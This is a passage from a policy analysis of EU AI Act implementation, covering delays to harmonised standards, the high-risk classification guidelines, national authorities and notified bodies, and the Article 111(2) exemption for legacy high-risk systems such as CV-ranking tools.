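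The quality management draft was the first to go through an enquiry, and it failed. Too few national bodies voted for it, both by number and when weighted by population, and national bodies submitted 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee spent five days in London in March working through the disputed comments. The draft still went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to the standards shop iTeh Standards.

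This partly answers the critics, because national bodies could still stop a text they disliked. It also shows that the shortcut saves little time if drafts are not good enough to pass. If the quality management draft had narrowly passed, the committee could have published it with hundreds of comments unanswered.

Outsiders still find the process hard to follow. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the committee keeps its agendas, minutes and members' affiliations from the public, and that large technology companies dominate it. The Commission replied that, according to a survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. Of 195 eligible participants, 146 answered the survey, and ETUC cautions that the sample may not be representative. In April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in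 *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important questions about transparency remained open.

The complaint could affect the timetable as well as the committee's reputation, because a standard that people distrust is more likely to draw a formal objection. Parliament or a member state can object even after the Commission has cited a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

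### The position of each standard

CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, a standard on quality management, in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, it covers governance, documentation and control throughout an AI system's life. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, dated 14 October according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Parliament's research service also gives the date as October 2026 and adds that the other standards were still in development.

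The citation helps a provider show that it meets Article 17, which requires a quality management system, but it creates no presumption that the AI system itself complies. A vendor could follow EN 18286 closely and still sell a CV-ranking tool that places women too low.

The table builds on a July 2026 list of draft standards in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité. The enquiry dates and publication forecasts come from iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026).

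| Subject | Standard or draft | Latest known stage | Forecast publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal since October 2026 | July 2026 (actual) |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026 | 30 March 2027 |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |
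| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 | – |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 | – |
| Data quality (Article 10) | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 | – |
| Bias (Article 10) | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 | – |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Several, including prEN 18281 on computer vision | In development, July 2026 | – |
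| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 | – |

On these forecasts, CEN and CENELEC will miss their end-of-2026 target for every standard except the first. Their earlier plans also slipped. In December 2025 the committee expected to open an enquiry on 23 January 2026 on a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight. It later split the draft into three parts, and the part on logging reached its enquiry four months late. The committee had hoped to open the enquiry on conformity assessment by February, but that draft was still in development in July.

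The enquiry on the part covering accuracy and robustness was due to start in February 2026 under the number 18229-2, which is now used for the part on transparency. Luxembourg's list shows no general standard on accuracy and robustness, but it includes only major projects, so the committee may be continuing the work under another number.

Companies are nevertheless better informed than they were at the start of 2026, when most of the drafts were confidential. Anyone can now buy the drafts that have reached the enquiry stage. In Germany the risk management draft costs €173.40 or more, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A vendor that reads it can do much of the work before the final version appears, but may have to redo some of it.

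### Which standards could miss December 2027

A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it. The Commission took 94 days to cite EN 18286 after its adoption on 12 July. If it takes as long to cite the others and the forecasts hold, it will cite the cybersecurity standard in mid-April 2027, the risk management standard in early July and the logging standard at the beginning of September. Providers would then have five months to apply the risk management standard before 2 December 2027, and three months to apply the logging standard.

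The forecast for the risk management standard leaves little room for delay. Finland took comments on the draft from 10 May to 9 July 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18228* (2026), but Germany took them from 11 September to 11 November. The quality management standard was adopted about five and a half months after its enquiry ended. If the committee needs as long after German comments close, it will finish the risk management standard in late April 2027, a month later than forecast. The Commission could still cite the standard that summer.

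The standards on data and bias are at greater risk of being late. In February 2026 the committee planned to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June, for the check that now comes before every enquiry. The risk management draft took about five months to get from that step to its enquiry, partly because its scope still needed approval, and its publication is forecast for almost eleven months after that. At the same pace, the data and bias standards would be published in October 2027, and the Commission would cite them in January 2028, a month after the duties begin.

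This is a rough estimate based on a single comparable draft. The committee could finish some months earlier by skipping the formal vote, or some months later if an enquiry fails, as the first one did. But the estimate allows no time for delays, and the committee has so far missed more of its dates than it has met.

Vendors of CV-ranking tools most need standards on data and bias, and those standards could be the last to arrive.

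The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC also expires on 28 February 2027, before the forecast publication of the risk management and logging standards. A standard counts as harmonised only if the standards bodies adopted it in response to a Commission request, so the Commission will probably have to extend the request. It has done so before, and the extension should be a formality unless the Commission uses it to reopen the content.

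If a standard is not delivered, the Commission can write common specifications, which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that did not meet the Act's requirements. Guidance would be quicker to produce, but a company that followed it would still have to prove its own compliance. The Commission would have to start on common specifications well before December 2027 for them to be useful, possibly before it knows whether the standards will be late.

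### The guidelines on what counts as high-risk

The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were due on 2 February 2026. A week earlier, Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general at the Commission, said that the guidelines had to provide legal certainty and needed more work, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. The Commission hoped at the time to publish a draft in February, but did not publish it until 19 May. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the consultation closed on 23 June.

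Even the draft clarifies points that companies had been asking about. According to a second Mondaq article, it treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a CV-ranking tool into separate programs that extract skills, score them and sort the scores. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose.

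The draft counts software that optimises combustion in a gas boiler as a safety component, even if the provider calls it an efficiency tool, because a failure could cause a fire or carbon monoxide poisoning. Some manufacturers had hoped to avoid high-risk status where product law lets them check their own products after applying harmonised standards. The draft rejects this reading for toys and machinery.

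The Commission published the draft two months before the amending regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component, so it must revise at least part of the text on products. The boiler example would probably still hold, because a failure would still endanger people. Harder cases, such as software that schedules lift maintenance, need guidance that the May draft could not fully provide.

The original Act would have given Annex III providers six months between the guidelines and their duties. To give them the same notice now, the Commission has to adopt the final guidelines by 2 June 2027. It should be able to do so, since it has a draft and the consultation is over. Earlier adoption would still help small firms that do not know whether their product is high-risk.

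### National authorities and notified bodies

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves notified bodies. Denmark met the deadline with a law that took effect that day. Ireland had named 15 authorities by September 2025, Italy's law entered into force in October, and Finland's followed on 1 January 2026. Germany's cabinet did not approve a bill to put the Federal Network Agency in charge until February 2026, six months after the deadline.

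Passing a law is also easier than staffing an authority to enforce it. An inspector who examines a CV-ranking tool has to judge whether the vendor tested it on suitable data and whether the vendor's explanation for any difference in results between men and women is sound. Article 70 requires authorities to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, but AI companies compete for many of the same people. Countries must report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and staff. The next reports are due on 2 August 2027, four months before the Annex III duties begin, and should give a better picture of readiness than a list of the authorities' names.

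A late authority causes a different problem from a late standard. Most Annex III providers assess their own systems, so they can comply and sell in a country that has no working authority. Applicants and borrowers suffer, because nobody there checks the provider's compliance or acts on their complaints. Late authorities are therefore a poor reason to give companies still more time.

Some companies cannot sell without a notified body. To become one, a testing organisation applies to its country's notifying authority, which examines its competence and independence and then informs the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if an accreditation certificate supports the application, or two months if not. The examination can take far longer than the objection period, and it cannot start until the country has a notifying authority.

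Late standards increase the need for these bodies. Article 43 allows providers of biometric systems to assess their own systems only if they use standards or common specifications. If the standards on data and bias are missing in December 2027, a provider of facial recognition software will need an outside assessment even if it has followed every standard that exists. For systems meant for the police or migration authorities, the market surveillance authority does that assessment. Other providers will have to find a notified body while their competitors are looking for one too.

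Makers of medical devices and lifts have until August 2028 to comply, and many already work with a notified body under the laws that cover their products. That body still has to show that it can assess AI systems. An engineer who has inspected lift brakes for 20 years may know nothing about testing an AI vision system.

### Laws the EU has postponed more than once

Parliament and the Council can move the fixed dates again, as they have done with other laws.

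The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 was due to apply from 26 May 2020, but lawmakers delayed it by a year because of the pandemic. Devices with certificates under the older rules could stay on sale until May 2024. In 2023 lawmakers extended that period to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, because notified bodies could not work through all the applications in time and hospitals might have lost devices they relied on.

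To get the extra time, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by that September. The AI Act's delay has no such conditions. If lawmakers postpone the Act again, they could limit the extra time to providers that can show a finished risk assessment or an application to a notified body. This would address the complaint that delays reward companies that did not prepare.

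The deforestation regulation requires companies to show that goods such as coffee, cocoa and timber do not come from recently cleared forest. Its duties for larger companies were due to start on 30 December 2024. Lawmakers moved them to the end of 2025, and then to the end of 2026. The Commission mainly cited doubts about whether its IT system could handle the expected number of declarations to justify the second delay. Lawmakers used the same amendment to simplify some duties and order a review that might lead to more changes.

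The EU granted the second delays because the notified bodies for medical devices and the database for deforestation were not ready. Companies controlled neither, so giving them more time did not fix either problem. The AI Act could also need a second delay if the standards on data and bias, or the notified bodies for biometric systems, are not ready by the new dates.

The EU can postpone a law late, as it did twice with the deforestation law. Both times the Commission proposed the change in October and lawmakers adopted it in December, days before the duties would have begun. The AI Act's delay took eight months, so at that pace the Commission would have to propose another by early April 2027. Its review of digital law, planned for the first quarter, would be a convenient time to do so. Even if the Commission proposes nothing in spring, the EU could still pass a simple change of dates in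 the autumn.

These two laws are examples of repeated delay, but they do not show how common it is. The General Data Protection Regulation began to apply on 25 May 2018 as planned, although several countries had not finished their national laws and many companies were not ready. That regulation did not depend on technical standards as the AI Act does, but it shows that the EU can keep to a date when preparation is incomplete.

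Moving the dates again would make the new ones hard to believe, which could discourage a second delay. But most of the members who abstained in June 2026 did so because they wanted more simplification. If they joined even part of the majority that voted for the first delay, a second one would pass easily.

On present evidence, December 2027 looks realistic for most of the duties but doubtful for those on data and bias. August 2028 looks realistic for the standards, because it allows eight more months to finish them, but less certain for notified bodies. The doubts about data and bias would justify guidance or common specifications on those subjects, or at most a short delay limited to them, but not postponing duties that need no standard.

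### Signs to look for by mid-2027

Most of the evidence needed to judge the December 2027 date should be available by the end of June 2027. The date will look sound if the following has happened by then:

- The Commission has cited the cybersecurity standard, and CEN and CENELEC have published the one on risk management.
- The drafts on data and bias have passed their enquiries. To allow the 94 days that the Commission needed for EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC would have to publish both by 30 August.
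- The drafts on transparency and human oversight are equally far along.
- The Commission has extended its request to CEN and CENELEC beyond February.
- The final guidelines on high-risk classification have been available since the beginning of June at the latest.
- Every country has an authority with the legal power to inspect and fine, and with technical staff in post.
- Providers of biometric systems can choose between several notified bodies that are accepting applications.

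The enquiries on the draft data and bias standards will be the best early sign of whether the standards will be ready on time. If either draft fails its enquiry, or has not reached it by the spring, that standard will almost certainly miss the December date. The Commission would then have to decide within weeks whether to write common specifications. If it waited until the autumn, it could offer little except guidance or another delay.

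## High-risk systems sold before the new dates

Many high-risk AI systems will not have to meet the new duties in December 2027, even if the standards and authorities are ready in time. Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers both the company that sells a system and the companies that use it. It has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities.

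Exempt systems must still comply with the Act's bans and with other EU law, such as data protection and equality law. Read literally, Article 111(2) exempts their operators from everything else in the Act, including the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. On that reading, a chatbot that interviews applicants would have to identify itself only until December 2027. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended this, and recital 39 of the amending regulation exempts older systems only from "additional" obligations.

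### The old and new cut-off dates

Article 111 originally exempted high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026, according to the text on activeMind.legal's *Article 111* page. The amending regulation replaced that date with "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113". Chapter III has several dates, because its section on notified bodies has applied since August 2025. But recital 39 refers to the time before "the relevant provisions" apply, so the cut-off for each type of system is almost certainly the day its high-risk duties begin.

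| Type of system | Old cut-off | New cut-off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
| Annex I | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 24 months later |

For Annex I systems, the delay moved the cut-off by two years but the duties by only one. AI safety software for a lift is now exempt if it goes on sale in January 2027. Under the original text, it would have had to comply from August 2027, because that sale date was after the 2026 cut-off.

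The later cut-off exempts more systems. A CV-ranking tool that first goes on sale in March 2027 would have needed a conformity assessment under the old dates, and now may never need one. A provider can also completely redesign a tool already on sale in 2025 in the summer of 2027 and keep it exempt, as long as the new version is on the market before December.

Under the new wording, any further delay would also extend the exemption. If lawmakers postponed the duties for Annex III systems again, for example to December 2028, every system sold during the extra year would become exempt without an amendment to Article 111.

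### How one sale covers later copies

Article 111(2) does not specify whether a copy sold in 2029 counts as an old system or a new one. EU product law normally treats each unit separately, so a manufacturer cannot keep producing an old model after new rules begin just because it sold some units earlier. Under Recital 39, however, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off may go on selling other units of the same "type and model" as long as the design stays unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, also treats the sale of the first unit as decisive.

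This works reasonably well for a lift controller with a model number, but it is harder to apply to software because the regulation does not define "type and model". A vendor may sell version 4.0 of a hiring tool in November 2027 and version 4.3 a year later, or configure the tool differently for each employer.

A single early sale could therefore be worth a lot to a vendor. The Act treats a system as placed on the market when it is first supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if the customer pays nothing. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes how developers give selected customers "private previews" of unfinished products, and notes that it is unclear whether a preview counts as placing a product on the market. Developers normally want previews to count as testing, because testing can keep them outside the Act.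 But in November 2027, some will have a reason to argue that a preview did place their product on the market.

### One hiring tool in four situations

Suppose a vendor first sells a CV-ranking tool in the EU in November 2027.

| Situation | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| The vendor sells it to private employers and never changes it | Never |
| The vendor redesigns it in 2028 | From the redesign |
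| The vendor gives it a new underlying model in 2028 | From the switch, if the change is significant |
| The vendor intends it for a public employment service | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

If a vendor began selling a tool that ranks job applicants before the new deadline and has not changed it since, it can sell the tool to a new customer in 2031 without a conformity assessment. That customer does not have to keep logs or tell applicants that software ranked them. A competitor that launches a nearly identical tool on 3 December 2027 has to meet every requirement. Two people who apply for similar jobs on the same day may therefore have different rights, depending on when each employer's software first went on sale.

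In 2028, the vendor adds a feature that analyses applicants' video recordings and extends the tool to existing employees who want a promotion. Schnurr considers almost the same changes, made by a retailer's HR department, likely to be a substantial modification. If so, the vendor would have to complete a conformity assessment before selling the new version. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), technical documentation is harder to compile after development has finished. This vendor would have to reconstruct choices it made years earlier.

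An employer that makes such changes itself can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The original vendor would normally have to supply information and technical access, but it may never have written the documents the employer needs.

The vendor might replace only the language model inside the tool with a newer one. Schnurr treats a similar switch as an open question for systems that have been through a conformity assessment, even if it significantly changes the accuracy of their predictions. For those systems, the answer depends on whether the provider planned for the switch in the assessment, but the exempt tool has never had a conformity assessment.

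The original Act's preamble suggests that switching to a new model will often end the exemption. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so lead to a new assessment. A new model is likely to affect the ranking of applicants far more than a new operating system would. The vendor has a better case for keeping the exemption if it can show that the old and new models rank the same CVs almost identically.

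If a tool is intended for a public employment service, the vendor and the service both have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the tool never changes. Lawmakers justified this stricter rule by the need for public accountability. They postponed the start of the duties but not the 2030 deadline, so the time between the two shrank from four years to two years and eight months.

Some articles, including the one by Soares, wrongly give 31 December 2030 as the deadline for public authorities. That date comes from Article 111(1), which covers AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems, such as its shared databases for visas and border checks. Both dates appear in one sentence of the preamble, which may explain the mistake.

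The outcome is less clear if the vendor markets its tool only to private companies and a public employment service buys it anyway. The 2030 deadline covers systems "intended to be used by public authorities", and the vendor could argue that it never intended this use. A careful public buyer would settle the point in the contract.

### What counts as a significant change

Article 111(2) does not define "significant changes in their designs", but lawmakers regarded the phrase as "equivalent in substance" to "substantial modification", according to the European Commission's *Recital 177* page. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies its intended purpose.

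This definition does not fit exempt systems well. They have no initial conformity assessment, so their providers have not formally planned for any change. On a strict reading, every update that affects accuracy or bias would end the exemption. The Act also allows some systems to keep learning after sale, but only within limits that the provider set and assessed in advance. Exempt systems cannot meet that condition either.

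The texts also differ on changes of purpose. Article 111(2) and recital 39 mention only changes to the design, while recital 177 also mentions changes to the intended purpose. For example, a vendor might start selling an unchanged CV-ranking tool for deciding which employees to dismiss. The article's wording supports keeping the exemption, but the stated equivalence with "substantial modification" suggests that it should end.

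Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. Schnurr gives several examples of changes that an employer might make to a hiring tool:

- It retrains the tool on the last 12 months of applications, which slightly changes the results for different groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides.
- It extends a tool meant for entry-level jobs to every job it advertises.

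The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. An exempt tool does not have to comply, so a workable version of this test would be whether the update changes how well the tool would meet the requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Retraining the tool might change this, but fixing a spelling mistake in a menu would not.

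Small updates can also add up to a large change. If each monthly update replaced one of the 20 applicants on the tool's shortlist, no single update would look significant, but after two years the whole shortlist could be different. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns of the extra burden. For exempt systems, authorities should probably compare the current version with the one on sale just before the cut-off, because recital 39 protects a design that "remains unchanged".

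Schnurr wants the definition to exclude routine updates, so that fear of new obligations does not deter companies from improving their systems. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that included the paper, although Schnurr alone is responsible for its conclusions. The argument is reasonable for a system that has already passed a conformity assessment, since a lenient definition only spares its provider another assessment. But if the same definition governs Article 111(2), it also lets systems that have never been assessed go without an assessment for longer.

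A strict definition could also discourage vendors from fixing faults. If the vendor of an exempt tool discovers in 2029 that the tool ranks people with career breaks too low, retraining it could fix the problem but also end the exemption. Equality law would still give the vendor a reason to fix the ranking. The Blue Guide might offer a solution, because one of its criteria for a substantial modification is that the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. The AI Act's own definition has no such condition, as Schnurr points out, so the Commission would have to explain how to treat changes that only make a system safer.

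### The guidance so far

The European Commission's *Article 96* text requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In January, the Commission promised in *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) to provide guidance on a broad range of practical questions during the year. A Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, lists updates and modifications to systems already on the market among the planned subjects. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming. Like the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, they would not bind the courts.

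Until companies have that guidance, they can look to the closest example in other EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products and defines a substantial modification in much the same way. The Commission published guidance on that law in July 2026, with 67 practical examples (European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). According to Schnurr, the criteria in an earlier draft included whether an update creates new ways to attack a product or makes a known risk more likely or more harmful. A vendor of a hiring tool could apply similar criteria to bias, but would have to choose its own thresholds.

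Medical device guidance includes a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant software changes. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, has studied how to measure changes in the behaviour of a modified general-purpose model, to help decide when it should count as a new one. The JRC studied models rather than hiring tools, but testing behaviour before and after a change could also help assess a model switch.

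### The warning of a rush to market

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original AI Act, told Soares in April 2026 that a hiring system sold before 2 December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and predicted that companies would bring forward their riskiest launches. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory expected that a large share of the high-risk systems sold before that date would never have to comply, and warned that some companies might rush risky systems to market to save the cost of compliance.

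Caroli's reading of the law is correct for private customers. Vranken's prediction about the share of systems is less certain because it depends on how many go to public authorities, how often vendors redesign the rest and how strictly authorities define a significant change. The prediction of a rush also depends on whether compliance costs enough to make an early launch worthwhile.

The Commission estimated in 2021 that compliance and verification together would cost less than €20,000 per system. Few companies would launch an unfinished product to save so little. If the real cost is many times higher, as many companies expect, they have a much stronger incentive to launch early. Companies that describe the duties as very expensive therefore make it more believable that there will be a rush to sell systems before the new dates.

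### Replies to the warning

Lawmakers wanted the exemption to provide legal certainty, give companies time to adapt and avoid sudden interruptions for people who already use a system. Other EU laws contain similar clauses. The Cyber Resilience Act generally applies its product requirements to goods sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them later. Older medical devices could also stay on sale under their previous certificates if their design and purpose did not change significantly.

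The comparison supports having an exemption, but not necessarily one this broad. The transition for medical devices has an end date, and manufacturers had to meet conditions to get the extra time. The AI Act sets no end date for private customers and requires nothing of the vendor in return. Physical products also wear out, whereas a vendor can keep copying an exempt program for new customers as long as the design stays unchanged.

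Software rarely stays the same for long. A hiring tool built on another company's language model may have to change when that company withdraws the model, and customers also expect new features. Many exemptions could therefore end within a few years, but only if authorities treat these changes as significant. A bank's simple credit-scoring formula, which needs few updates, could stay exempt much longer.

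Buyers might also insist on compliance. A large employer may prefer a hiring tool with a CE mark, especially if it worries about discrimination claims or wants one set of procedures for all its software. In May 2026, ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market* reported that industry welcomed the delay but that companies still had to pay attention to how they govern AI. This advice about good management does not show that buyers will reject exempt tools. Some employers may even prefer them, because they would avoid their own duties on oversight, logs and informing applicants.

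### What would show a rush

There is no published evidence of a rush so far. The three warnings in Soares's article are predictions made before the final law. It is too early to expect much evidence, since a vendor that wants the exemption has until 1 December 2027 to make its first sale.

The EU database will not show whether vendors rushed to sell high-risk systems before the new dates, because vendors do not have to register exempt systems. If few hiring tools appear there in early 2028, it could mean that vendors launched them in 2027 to avoid the rules, that they are ignoring the law, or that they had little to launch. The regulation also does not require vendors to declare when they first sold an exempt system or which version they sold. An authority that doubts a vendor's claim to the exemption in 2029 may have to establish these facts from contracts, invoices and old copies of the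 software.

Researchers could still look for a rush by counting monthly launches. The clearest sign would be a sharp rise in new hiring and credit tools in the autumn of 2027, followed by a drop from December. A rise alone would prove little, because companies are launching more AI products of every kind, so researchers would need to compare the figures with launches of software that is not high-risk, such as payroll programs, and of similar hiring tools outside the EU.

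Researchers should also examine product updates. Vendors may bring major redesigns forward to November 2027 and then release only small changes, or keep an old version for European customers while customers elsewhere get a new one. A count of new products would miss both. Release notes, customer contracts and a survey asking vendors when they first sold each version in the EU would reveal more, especially if researchers began collecting this evidence before the cut-off.
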